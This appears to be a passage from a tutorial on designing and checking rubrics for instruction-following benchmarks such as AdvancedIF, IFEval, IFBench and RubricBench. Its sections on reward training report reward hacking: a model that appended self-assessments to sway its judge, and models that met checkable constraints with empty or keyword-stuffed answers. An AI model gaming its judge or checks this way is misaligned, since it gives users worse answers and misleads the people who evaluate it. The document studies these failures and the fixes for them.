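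People wrote all the requests and criteria in *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in November 2025. Its 1,645 conversations fall into three groups: 402 single requests, each with at least six instructions; 736 conversations in which the model must remember earlier instructions; and 507 that test whether it follows a system prompt. For the longer conversations, experts chatted with a model and then wrote a final instruction in response to its replies.

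The person who wrote the final instruction also wrote its rubric of up to 20 criteria, which others reviewed over several rounds. Having one writer for both reduces the risk of basing the rubric on a misreading of the instruction. But the writer may not notice that the instruction is unclear, since they already know what they meant. This is a good reason to have a reviewer read the instruction before seeing the rubric.

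The AdvancedIF researchers kept only requests on which a model had failed. This makes the benchmark harder, but it also increases the share of any impossible requests, because every model fails them. Suppose 3% of draft requests are impossible and the model fails 30% of the others. Out of 1,000 drafts, the filter would keep all 30 impossible ones and 291 of the rest, so about 9% of the benchmark would be impossible. The filter also disadvantages the model used for filtering, and probably closely related models. The researchers acknowledge that requests chosen this way may not represent ordinary use.

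### ComplexConstraints

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller benchmark with much longer rubrics. The benchmark has 75 public prompts and 1,559 criteria, an average of about 21 per prompt, and a separate set of 1,000 prompts for training. All the paper's authors work for Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in expert-written data, so their claims about the value of such data need more scrutiny than their description of the method.

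The prompts imitate professional work. In one that Surge AI describes, four members of a film crew have tested positive for COVID. The model has to write a memo to the crew without naming the four, list their contacts, revise the shooting schedule within union rules and write to the insurer that guarantees the film's completion. The rubric for this task has 33 criteria. Many requirements in the benchmark depend on each other or apply only under certain conditions. No model on the June 2026 leaderboard met every criterion on more than 40.4% of the tasks.

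An expert drafted each prompt along with a reference answer, which gives some assurance that the task is possible. The rubric was then written with the reference answer at hand. After that, a second expert reviewed everything independently, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements.

Before using a criterion, its author also tested it on a judge model. The author marked the reference answer by hand and checked that the judge gave the same verdict. If the verdicts differed, the author looked for an ambiguity in the criterion's wording and revised it. The author then edited the answer so that the correct verdict changed, for instance from pass to fail, and checked that the judge's verdict changed too.

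One criterion that failed this test required a poem to "avoid alliteration". The judge objected to the phrase "his heart", because both words begin with *h*. The author revised the criterion to specify poetic alliteration, the repetition of stressed consonant sounds at the start of words. The phrase no longer counted, because "his" is normally unstressed. After this change, the judge agreed with the author on both versions of the answer.

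For the shop's refund criterion, the simplest edit changes "50%" to "100%". An edit that is harder to catch is "The agent corrected the refund from 50% to 100%", which is wrong but still contains the right figure. A judge that only looks for "50%" would catch the first error and miss the second, so the author should try both.

This procedure shows that the judge and the author read a criterion the same way, at least for the answers they tried. It can't show that the criterion is worth having, because a judge can apply a pointless criterion correctly.

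### Explicit and implicit criteria

ComplexConstraints labels each criterion as objective or subjective and as explicit or implicit. It uses "implicit" in much the same sense as ResearchRubrics. Surge AI gives the example of a restaurant manager who asks for a staff schedule and mentions that some employees observe religious dietary rules. The manager shouldn't have to add that these employees can't prepare pork.

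*Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark for Saudi dialect and culture, uses the label "explicit" differently, to record whether the answer must state something outright or may convey it indirectly. A builder who uses both labels should give them different names.

What the user wants sometimes conflicts with the literal request. In another of Surge AI's examples, a user asks how to get the last three characters of each filename to extract the file extensions. Extensions vary in length, so code that returns exactly three characters does what the user asked but doesn't reliably extract the extension. To avoid rewarding such answers, ComplexConstraints restates what the user wants, and why, before setting any criteria.

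They also read several models' answers first, which helps them anticipate mistakes. The rubric writers for another benchmark, RubricBench, were not shown the answers, so that the criteria would depend only on the request. Some evidence supports reading answers first, at least when models write the rubrics. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on choosing the better of two answers. The model was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric, 42.9% with a rubric it had written from the request alone, and 66.8% with one it had written after also seeing sample answers.

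People may depend less on examples, and a rubric based on a few models' answers can miss mistakes that only other models make. A sensible compromise is to write a first list from the request alone, then read some answers and add whatever the list missed. The builder can test each addition by asking whether the user would be annoyed if an answer failed it. For example, an invented fact would annoy the shop, but a missing greeting probably wouldn't.

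### How finely to split the criteria

The usual advice is to test one thing per criterion. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) gives the example of a criterion that requires an answer to identify George Washington as the first US president and mention that he served two terms. An answer that only identifies Washington fails, and the score doesn't show which half was missing. The guidelines recommend splitting most criteria that contain "and".

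In a borderline case from AdvancedIF, a user asks for a list of hiking trails with each name in a bold, italic and underlined header, and one criterion covers all three styles. The answer used only bold, so it failed, just as an answer with no formatting would have. Splitting the criterion into three would distinguish these answers, but it would also triple the headers' influence on the score.

Criteria can be split too finely. If the shop checked each digit of the order number separately, an answer that gave 84213 instead of 48213 would earn credit for three of the five digits, even though it would send the bookkeeper to the wrong order. Mehta and colleagues aim for the smallest meaningful unit because partial credit for fragments can reward confidently wrong answers.

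Splitting a criterion also changes the weights. With *n* equally weighted criteria, each accounts for 1/*n* of the score. Splitting one of them into *k* parts raises that requirement's share to *k* / (*n* + *k* − 1). If the shop has seven criteria and splits the refund criterion into four, the refund's share rises from 14% to 40%.

Extra criteria also add little information when they tend to pass and fail together. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on how often a rubric picks the wrong one of two answers. The limit falls as the criteria's combined signal grows relative to their combined noise. In the simplest case, *m* equally weighted criteria each have signal *μ* and noise variance *σ*², and the noise in any two has correlation *ρ*. The ratio that matters is then

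*mμ*² / (*σ*²(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)).

Going from 10 criteria to 20 doubles this ratio if the noise is uncorrelated, but raises it by only about 5% if the correlation is 0.5.

Their own method splits any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers meet, then removes overlapping criteria and gives correlated ones less weight. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 73.3%, or 70.0% with equal weights, so most of the gain did not depend on the weighting. The method is designed to tell answers apart, but a test of instruction following also needs criteria that nearly every answer meets, because the shop would still want to know if a new model started replying in Spanish.

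### A bad rubric and a repaired one

The first rubric below contains several common faults.

| Bad criterion | Problem |
|---|---|
| 1. Has three numbered points and fewer than 80 words | Combines two requirements |
| 2. Mentions a refund | Rewards a fragment |
| 3. Mentions a percentage | Rewards a fragment and fails "half the price" |
| 4. Gives the correct refund decision | Doesn't state the decision |
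| 5. Doesn't promise a full refund | Overlaps with criterion 4 |
| 6. Gives the order number | Doesn't state the number |
| 7. Protects the customer's privacy | Vague, since an order number might count as private |
| 8. Is accurate | Vague, and counts a wrong refund again |

The repaired version also has eight criteria.

| Repaired criterion | Label |
|---|---|
| 1. Consists of three numbered points | Explicit |
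| 2. Has fewer than 80 words | Explicit |
| 3. Gives the order number as 48213 | Explicit |
| 4. Gives the final refund as 50% or an equivalent, such as "half the price" | Explicit |
| 5. Doesn't contain the customer's name, Dana Reed, or either part of it | Explicit |
| 6. Is in English | Implicit |
| 7. Makes no unsupported claims, apart from any errors in the order number or refund | Implicit |
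| 8. Says that the item arrived broken or damaged | Implicit |

Criterion 8 replaces the earlier suggestion that a colleague should be able to tell what went wrong and how the agent resolved it. Including the resolution would have counted the refund twice.

Suppose one summary gives the refund as 100% but gets everything else right. Another gives the right refund but breaks three of the shop's requirements by naming Dana Reed and running to 120 words in a single paragraph. Under the bad rubric, the first summary scores 5 out of 8, because the wrong refund fails criteria 4, 5 and 8, and the second scores 6. Under the repaired rubric, the first scores 7 and the second 5. If the shop still thinks 7 is too generous for a wrong refund, it can openly give criterion 4 more weight.

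Models cannot yet review rubrics reliably. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 60 expert-written rubrics were deliberately damaged, for example by merging or duplicating criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 had to name the fault or say there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. Automatic measures can also mislead, since merging criteria made the remaining ones look more relevant on average.

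### Rubrics written by models

Having a model write the criteria would save most of the cost. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *RubricBench*, using 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a known human preference. They selected hard pairs from existing collections, including pairs in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. For each request, two annotators separately wrote yes/no criteria, and a senior reviewer merged the lists into one rubric of two to ten items, keeping only criteria on which they agreed.

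Judge models then chose the better answer in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the human-written one. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of the seven models.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

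Across all seven models, human rubrics beat the models' own by 22 to 28 percentage points. Weak judging doesn't explain the gap, because human evaluators also did worse with model-written rubrics. On a sample of 100 pairs, they were right 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with rubrics that Gemini had written.

Model-written rubrics fail most clearly on requests that nobody can fulfil as written. One user asked for code that converts database queries from one language to another in "all the cases". The human-written rubric required the answer to acknowledge that this was unrealistic and define what it would cover. The model's rubric required particular programming tools and treated complete coverage as achievable, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything.

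RubricBench also compared generated criteria with human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26 to 54% of the human criteria, and 54 to 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human one. RubricBench calls this second figure a hallucination rate, which seems too harsh because many of the unmatched criteria were probably reasonable. The matching rule rejects a criterion that is broader than the human version, and a sensible criterion that the annotators left out also counts as a hallucination. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary a set of criteria were, it put 17.9% of the model-written ones in the lowest category, compared with 10.1% of the human ones.

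The gap in accuracy is probably smaller on ordinary requests, because the researchers selected pairs that mislead judges. Newer models may also write better rubrics, although the gap was about as large for GPT-5.1 as for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

Training a model on human examples can improve the rubrics it writes. AdvancedIF trained a Llama 4 model on at least 20,000 expert-written pairs of prompts and rubrics. The overlap between the model's rubrics and human ones rose from 0.639 to 0.790, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and extra criteria. For a test of 300 tasks, it would be simpler to have a model draft the criteria and a person correct them, as Xue and colleagues did for the medical tasks. The person should write a short list of criteria before seeing the draft, because missing criteria are harder to notice than bad ones.

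### Training and testing with the same kind of rubric

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a judge scores them against the rubric, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model trained this way may become better at following instructions, or only at satisfying the style of rubric and the judge used in training.

Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 of the ComplexConstraints training prompts. The average share of criteria it met on held-out prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A Qwen3 model about 60 times larger, without this training, met 73.9%. As Surge AI points out, the held-out prompts share their authors, templates and judge with the training prompts, so the result can't show whether the improvement is general.

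On AdvancedIF, the share of tasks on which the trained model met every criterion rose by 8.4 points, from 28.2% to 36.6%. This gain is measured on whole tasks and the 15.5-point gain on single criteria, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the improvement carried over.

AdvancedIF is also a less independent test than it seems. The paper says different rubric authors designed it independently, but Surge AI says it helped Meta build the benchmark. The two sets of rubrics may therefore have been written in similar ways. MultiChallenge, another group's benchmark of long conversations, provides better evidence. The trained model gained 10.1 points on it, and 22.1 points on the tasks that require remembering earlier instructions, although every training prompt was a single message.

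These results suggest that the model learned something general, but they come from a single training run. They also don't show that the expert-written rubrics were responsible. That would require training the same model on the same prompts with model-written rubrics, a comparison that Surge AI's commercial case depends on but the researchers didn't run.

Meta's own training experiment produced the largest gain on its own benchmark, AdvancedIF. Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick with rubrics from a generator that had learned from expert-written ones. The model gained 6.7 points on AdvancedIF, 2.9 on MultiChallenge and 0.1 on IFEval, where it already scored about 90%. It reached 58.1% on AdvancedIF when it was rewarded only for meeting every criterion, which is how the benchmark scores answers, and 53.6% when the reward was the share of criteria met.

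Early in this work, the model also learned to influence the judge by claiming that its answer followed all the instructions. When a user asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class, the model followed each joke with a note on the requirements the joke met. The researchers fixed this by adding two criteria to every rubric, one against such self-evaluation and one against answers that break off mid-sentence.

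If the shop trained a model on its own tasks, it should have different people write the final test from newer requests, and use a different judge. It should also ask some staff to compare summaries from before and after training without knowing which is which. If the scores rise but the staff see no improvement, the model has probably learned to satisfy the rubric without writing better summaries.

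## Checking criteria with a program

A program can check a criterion when the verdict depends only on the characters in the answer and on values the builder fixed in advance. Four of the eight criteria in the shop's repaired rubric qualify: three numbered points, fewer than 80 words, the order number 48213, and no mention of Dana Reed. Checking that the answer is in English is nearly as easy, since software can usually recognise the language of a whole paragraph.

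The other three criteria cover the refund, the damage to the kettle and unsupported claims. A reader has to check them, because a program that looks for fixed phrases would make the same mistakes as CELLO's keyword scores.

### The word limit and the numbered points

A check for the word limit takes four steps:

1. Delete the number at the start of each point.
2. Split the rest wherever there is a space or a line break.
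3. Count the pieces that contain at least one letter or digit.
4. Pass the answer if the count is 79 or less.

Each step resolves an ambiguity in "under 80 words". Without the first step, the program would count "1.", "2." and "3." as words, so a 78-word summary would come to 81 and fail. The third step keeps the program from counting a dash with spaces around it as a word.

The check for numbered points is shorter:

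1. Split the answer into lines and drop the blank ones.
2. Pass the answer if exactly three lines remain and they start with "1.", "2." and "3." in that order.

Some acceptable answers will still fail these checks.

| In the answer | Result under these rules | Alternative rule |
|---|---|---|
| "follow-up" | Counts as one word | Split at hyphens too, which gives two |
| "Here is the summary:" before the list | Fails the layout check and adds four words | Ignore a first line that ends in a colon |
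| A point that runs over two lines | Fails the layout check | Join an unnumbered line to the point above it |
| "1)" or a "1." in bold | Fails the layout check | Accept several styles of numbering |

How the program counts hyphenated words matters only near the word limit. If a summary must be under 80 words, one with 79 words fails if "follow-up" is counted as two words instead of one. The program can count both ways and fail the answer only if both counts reach 80.

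Whether the opening sentence counts as a failure depends on what the shop wants. A supervisor would hardly mind it, but it causes serious problems if the summaries go into a database that expects three lines. If the shop wants to rule out any extra text, it should add "write nothing else" to the task description, so that the test doesn't penalize models for breaking a rule they weren't given.

The program that checks whether a summary leaves out the customer's name, Reed, has to match whole words. If it searches for "reed" anywhere in the text, it will fail every summary that says the agent "agreed" to something.

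Audits suggest that programs wrongly fail answers more often than they wrongly pass them. For *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, the researchers rechecked 100 of the program's verdicts by hand. They overturned none of the 53 passes but 8 of the 47 fails. Some of these wrong fails came from checks on bullet lists and first words. In one case, the program took the "#" that marks a heading for the answer's first word. The researchers conclude that their published scores are lower bounds, but with only 53 passes checked, the true rate of wrong passes could still be about 5%.

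*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of programs that mark answers to mathematics and science questions, describes the same tendency. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers these programs accept are correct, but on average they accept only 86 to 93% of the correct answers. The review also describes a checker that wrongly accepts a number that is off by one whenever the right number is 10,000 or more, so it would accept 48214 as the shop's order number.

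### IFEval

The best-known set of such checks is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. The researchers, most of them at Google, wanted a test that needed no human markers or judge models. IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint. The constraints cover the number of words, sentences or paragraphs, required and forbidden words, the language of the answer, capital letters only, no commas, and a fixed closing phrase. For example, one prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words.

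To write the prompts, the researchers attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to simple requests. They used a language model to find illogical combinations, removed those, and had a language model reword the remaining prompts. Then they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

IFEval scores each answer in two ways. The strict check runs the program on the answer as the model wrote it. The loose check uses three possible edits, which remove the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, the first line, and the last line. It runs the program on all eight combinations of these edits, including the unedited answer, and counts the constraint as met if any version passes.

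The loose check would accept a summary from the shop's models even if it included "Here is the summary:" or put the numbers in bold. It can also pass answers that should clearly fail. Suppose a summary has three points of 30 words each. Its 90 words break the limit, but it passes because removing the last line leaves only 60. The same answer also passes the layout check, because the loose check tests each constraint separately and the full text has all three points. Zhou and colleagues warned that removing lines could hide broken word limits, and they recommend using the loose score only to complement the strict one.

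In 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of the prompts under the strict check and 79.3% under the loose one. For Google's PaLM 2 S, the figures were 43.1% and 47.0%.

A few of the original items were faulty. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list several that they corrected. One prompt required at least four "#" characters, but the program could count only the letters a to z. Another required the letter "o" at least six times, but the program checked for fewer than six. A third required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas and also to use no commas.

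### Answers with no content

IFEval's programs check whether a response meets the constraints in a prompt, but not whether it answers the request. To show how much this matters, Zhou and Shbita scored an imaginary model that answers every prompt with "AAA". It got 17.55 on IFEval, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, a very early language model. It passed constraints such as avoiding commas, using only capital letters and staying under a word limit, but failed those that depend on content.

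The result shows that a score of about 18 is no evidence of ability, but it doesn't show that a score of 90 is inflated, because "AAA" can't score anywhere near that. The more worrying cases come from strong models that could have answered properly.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested such models on IFBench, a successor to IFEval. Three judge models rated how well each answer addressed the request, from 1 to 10. Without a constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a proper explanation and was rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The program gave this answer full marks, but the judges rated it 2.00.

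Models in the study that scored higher on constraints tended to get lower ratings. Some constraints inevitably make an answer worse. For example, a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice will be a bad recipe. But an explanation can easily contain exactly five numbers, so DeepSeek's answer failed because of the model rather than the constraint.

The researchers use Bayes' rule to describe what the program leaves out. Let *x* be the request, *c* the constraints and *y* the answer. Then

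*p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) = *p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*c* | *x*).

The denominator is the same for every answer, so a good answer needs both factors in the numerator to be high. The program checks only the first factor, the probability that the answer meets the constraints. The second is how likely the answer is as a reply to the request alone.

The omission does more harm when developers use the same programs as a reward in training. Yoon and colleagues trained small models this way in five configurations. The models' average constraint score on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while the average rating of their answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* by Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), the paper that introduced IFBench, describes an extreme case. A model had to work out the best discount for a flower shop in an answer containing certain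 keywords. It printed the keywords repeatedly and never solved the problem.

Yoon and colleagues brought the second factor back by adding a bonus to the reward. They had the model, as it was before training, write one answer with the constraints and one without, then measured the probability it assigned to each as a reply to the request alone. A new answer earns the bonus if its probability lies between those two. An answer above that range earns no bonus, because models can make a text more probable by repeating phrases. With this reward, the constraint score rose less, to 34.64, but the rating held at 4.59.

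A test can also include a rule against empty answers. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic models, scores an answer zero on its version of IFEval if the answer is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, even if it meets the constraints. This rule would catch "AAA" and the repeated keywords, but it might miss a short, coherent answer to a different question, so the shop would still need a criterion about content.

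### Constraints that models have practised

IFEval's 25 types of constraint are public, and developers train on them. Pyatkin and colleagues cite Nvidia's technical report on its Nemotron-4 model, which describes combining artificial requests with constraints from IFEval's list. A high score may therefore reflect practice on these 25 types and be a poor guide to how a model would handle a type it has never seen.

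IFBench tests models on 58 new types of constraint, which the researchers wrote themselves or collected from people who use language models. In one, the answer must have two statements for every question. In another, each sentence must begin with the last word of the sentence before. The researchers added these constraints to previously unpublished requests from real users, and people checked that each request and its constraints made sense together. The benchmark has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each.

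The researchers wrote 29 other types for training, such as using no full stops or putting every word in square brackets, so developers can keep the 58 for the test. The two published lists still overlap slightly, as both include placing a keyword at a given position in a given sentence and writing palindromes.

When IFBench appeared in July 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Tülu 3 8B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. The researchers conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning they learned its particular constraints rather than the general skill of following instructions.

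The size of the gap is weak evidence of overfitting, because the researchers also chose the new constraints to be difficult. Even someone who had never seen either test would find it easier to avoid commas than to use only words whose length is a prime number. Measuring overfitting alone would require new constraints as easy as the old ones.

One experiment trained a model on IFEval's constraint types but with different numbers from those in the test, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. The model consistently did worse than one trained on the same range as the test. The constraint types and the checking program were identical, so the model had learned something narrower than "keep to the stated number of sentences".

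Models trained on some types of constraint also get somewhat better at others. Training an earlier version of Tülu 3 on the 29 new types and IFEval's 25 raised its score from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. The few types that appear in both the training data and IFBench can't account for the 19-point gain, because IFBench has 58 types.

### Small changes to the prompt

A model can also meet a constraint in one prompt and break it in a nearly identical one. Dong and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, first noticed this with word limits. They varied the limit in 48 IFEval prompts from 50 to 800 words in steps of 10. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made Qwen3-8B fail many prompts it had passed.

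IFEval++ adds nine near-identical prompts to each of IFEval's 541. Three reword the original. Three add a requirement that is compatible with the original ones and that the scoring program doesn't check. The last three change a detail, such as the word limit or the topic. A language model wrote the new prompts, and another checked them against the scoring program's code to remove faulty ones.

Their measure, reliable@*k*, gives a group of *k* prompts a score of 1 if the model passes all of them and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over the groups. Suppose the shop tests four transcripts, each with three prompts: the original "under 80 words", the reworded "keep it to fewer than 80 words", and "under 90 words".

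| Transcript | Original | Reworded | New limit | reliable@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1 |
| Toaster | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1 |
| Lamp | Pass | Fail | Pass | 0 |
| Blender | Fail | Pass | Pass | 0 |

The model passes 3 of the 4 original prompts (75%) and 10 of all 12 (83%), but its reliable@3 is 2/4 = 50%.

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models. Qwen3-0.6B had the largest drop. It passed 58.0% of the original prompts but passed all ten prompts in only 22.2% of the groups, a drop of 35.8 percentage points, or 61.8% of its original score. GPT-5 had the smallest drop, from 95.9% to 78.4%. The models' ranking also changed. Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th of the 26 open models on the original prompts and 7th on reliable@10.

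The 61.8% figure compares passing one prompt with passing all ten in a group, which is harder even if the wording makes no difference. Zhou and Shbita cite it instead as the amount by which IFEval scores can fall when someone rewords the prompts. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten in 0.959¹⁰ = 66% of the groups. It did better than that because its failures were concentrated in certain groups.

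Wording is not the main cause either. GPT-5 passed the original prompt and all three rewordings in 90.4% of the groups. The figure was 88.7% for the prompts with a changed detail and 86.5% for those with an extra requirement. Both kinds of prompt are slightly different tasks and may simply be harder.

The researchers also measured how much of the drop is due to chance. They gave Llama-3.3-70B each original prompt ten times, with random variation in its answers. It passed all ten times on 85.6% of the prompts, compared with 92.1% accuracy on a single attempt, so repetition alone lowered its score by 6.5 points. Its reliable@10 was 71.0%, so the changes to the prompts seem to have lowered its score considerably more.

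Word limits were among the less reliable constraints. On average, six strong models had 89.7% accuracy on word limits but passed all ten prompts in only 63.3% of the groups. For titles, the figures were 99.1% and 96.0%. The shop should test its word limit with several numbers and phrasings, especially if different staff will write the requests.

### Where the scores stand

Both benchmarks mostly no longer separate the best models. Dong and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 95.9% on IFEval under the strict check, which leaves little room for improvement. Even models with 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80% by the time IFBench appeared.

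On 16 June 2026, less than a year after IFBench's release, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the test from its overall index of model ability "due to saturation", though it still runs the test on new models. In late November, the top score on its *IFBench Benchmark* page was 83.3%, for xAI's Grok 4.3, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9%.

Small models score nearly as high. Meta's report *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) gives 77.0% for that model, which runs on a home computer with 32 GB of graphics memory. The report gives 76.0% for Google's Gemma4-31B and 70.8% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B.

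Artificial Analysis uses 294 questions and runs each five times, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. At that size, the margin of error on a score of 83% is about 4 percentage points, so the scores can't reliably rank the top three models. It is unclear why no model scores higher. Some constraints may be too hard for current models, or some questions may be faulty, as a few of IFEval's were. To find out, a person would have to read the models' answers to the questions that every leading model fails.

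In the comparison by Yoon and colleagues, the models with the highest constraint scores had the largest drops in answer quality. So the rise from below 50% also doesn't mean that models answer requests better under constraints.

### When to use a program

Programs are still the best choice for much of the shop's test. A computer can count the words in 1,500 summaries in less than a second, at almost no cost. A program also gives the same summary the same verdict every time. Zhou and Shbita report that scores on ComplexBench can vary by up to 2% when the same judge model marks the same answers again. Consistency matters when the shop compares two versions of a model whose scores differ by a point or two.

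Anyone can also read a program's code and fix the line that causes an error, which isn't possible when a judge model miscounts. For example, Dong and colleagues traced IFEval's "#" error to a function that accepted only letters, and corrected it for every model at once.

These advantages outweigh the faults when the requirement is a matter of form and something else checks the content. If a text message can hold only 160 characters, or another program has to read the output, the check measures exactly what the user needs to know. But the advantages don't justify using the score to claim that a model follows instructions in general, because the program checks only the constraints that were easy to code.

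The shop can also keep using its checks after the test. If a summary has 84 words, the program can reject it and ask the model for another before anyone reads it. Dong and colleagues tried this on IFEval++, counting a prompt as passed if any of several answers passed. With three answers per prompt, the small Qwen3-4B beat the single-answer score of Llama-3.3-70B, the most reliable open model in their study. But the program would accept "1. Order 48213. 2. Done. 3. Done." on the first attempt, so the shop also needs a way to check what the summary says about the refund and the broken kettle.

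## Checking criteria with a judge model

A judge model needs only seconds to check the shop's three remaining criteria, which cover the refund, the damage and unsupported claims. But it makes mistakes, so the builder has to test it before trusting its verdicts.

### From InFoBench to current practice

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced a procedure that many later benchmarks have adapted. It splits 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions. One instruction is to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five of them positive, followed by a two-sentence summary. Its eight questions include whether there are exactly ten reviews and whether each is one sentence long. GPT-4 answered each question YES or NO, and a single two-sentence review was enough for a NO to the question about review length.

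To find out whether GPT-4 could replace human markers, the researchers compared three ways of marking five models' answers to 50 instructions.

| Marker | Cost | Time | Agreement with the expert majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | $1,416 | 24 hours | Reference |
| Crowd workers | $187.50 | 36 hours | 84% |
| GPT-4 | $19.40 | 1 hour | 89% |

In many of its errors, GPT-4 accepted a response that failed the criterion. It passed a 17-character string that should have had 20. Another model had to write an eviction notice for a tenant named John Smith, but wrote only that it had generated one for John Smith. GPT-4 still answered YES when asked whether the notice included the tenant's name.

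InFoBench's prompt contained the input text, the answer and a question. It left out the task description, because the researchers assumed that the questions covered it, and it didn't ask for a reason. Benchmark builders now usually show the judge the whole instruction and ask it to explain its verdict. For the shop's refund criterion, the procedure would be:

1. Give the judge the task description, the transcript, the summary and one criterion, "Gives the final refund as 50% or an equivalent, such as 'half the price'".
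2. Tell it to treat the transcript and the summary as material, so that it ignores the line about Spanish.
3. Ask it to quote the relevant part of the summary and explain whether it meets the criterion.
4. Ask it to finish with "yes" or "no", which a program records.

The reason should come before the verdict. A model writes its text in order, so an explanation that follows the verdict can't change it.

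### How a judge's errors affect the score

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of the criteria that answers meet and rejects 60% of those they don't. If the answers truly meet 900 of 1,000 criteria, the judge's verdicts look like this.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly met | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Truly unmet | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

The judge reports a pass rate of 89.5%, almost the same as the true 90%. But only 60 of its 105 "failed" verdicts (57%) are correct. A developer who read through these failures to see what the tested model gets wrong would find that in nearly half of them the response had met the criterion.

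The judge is right 91.5% of the time, only slightly more often than a judge that always answers "yes", which would be right 90% of the time. Two other measures correct for this. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of met criteria that the judge accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. This judge scores (95 + 60) / 2 = 77.5%, while one that always answers "yes" scores (100 + 0) / 2 = 50%, the same as random guessing.

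Cohen's kappa measures how far two markers agree beyond chance, given how often each of them says "yes". If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

The judge's verdicts match the truth in 91.5% of cases. Chance agreement would be 0.9 × 0.895 + 0.1 × 0.105 = 81.6%, so kappa is (0.915 − 0.816) / (1 − 0.816) = 0.54, compared with 0 for a judge that always answers "yes".

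The reported pass rate is close to the truth only because the 45 wrong rejections and 40 wrong acceptances nearly cancel. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relationship. If *t* is the true pass rate, *a* the share of met criteria that the judge accepts and *r* the share of unmet criteria that it rejects, then on average

reported rate = *at* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *t*).

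For the judge in the example, this is 0.4 + 0.55*t*. Models with true rates of 70% and 90% would get reported rates of 78.5% and 89.5%, so the 20-point gap between them would shrink to 11 points.

Judge errors matter more when an answer has to pass every criterion. If the errors are independent, a perfect answer with 20 criteria would pass them all 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time, and an answer that truly fails one of the 20 would pass them all 15% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster on certain answers, so more perfect answers would pass than this estimate suggests. The shop can reduce the problem by using the judge only for criteria that programs can't check reliably. If programs reliably check five of its eight criteria and this judge checks the other three, a perfect summary would pass 0.95³ = 86% of the time.

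### RubricEval

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, tested how well judges decide single criteria. Their benchmark, released in March 2026, has 3,486 judgments, each of which pairs a model's answer with one criterion. The researchers started with 20,685 criteria from existing benchmarks, including InFoBench, CFBench and AdvancedIF, and selected the difficult ones in three steps:

1. Four judge models marked the whole list of criteria for each answer. If all four agreed on a criterion, the researchers discarded it.
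2. The same four models judged each remaining criterion again by itself, with reasons. The 2,034 judgments on which they now agreed became the easy set.
3. For the rest, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four models' reasons and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 judgments on which these two agreed became the hard set, and the researchers discarded the others.

The table gives the balanced accuracy of eight judges on the hard set, along with any part they had in creating it.

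| Judge | Balanced accuracy (%) | Part in creating the hard set |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 84.81 | Set the labels |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.04 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.93 | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.55 | Set the labels |
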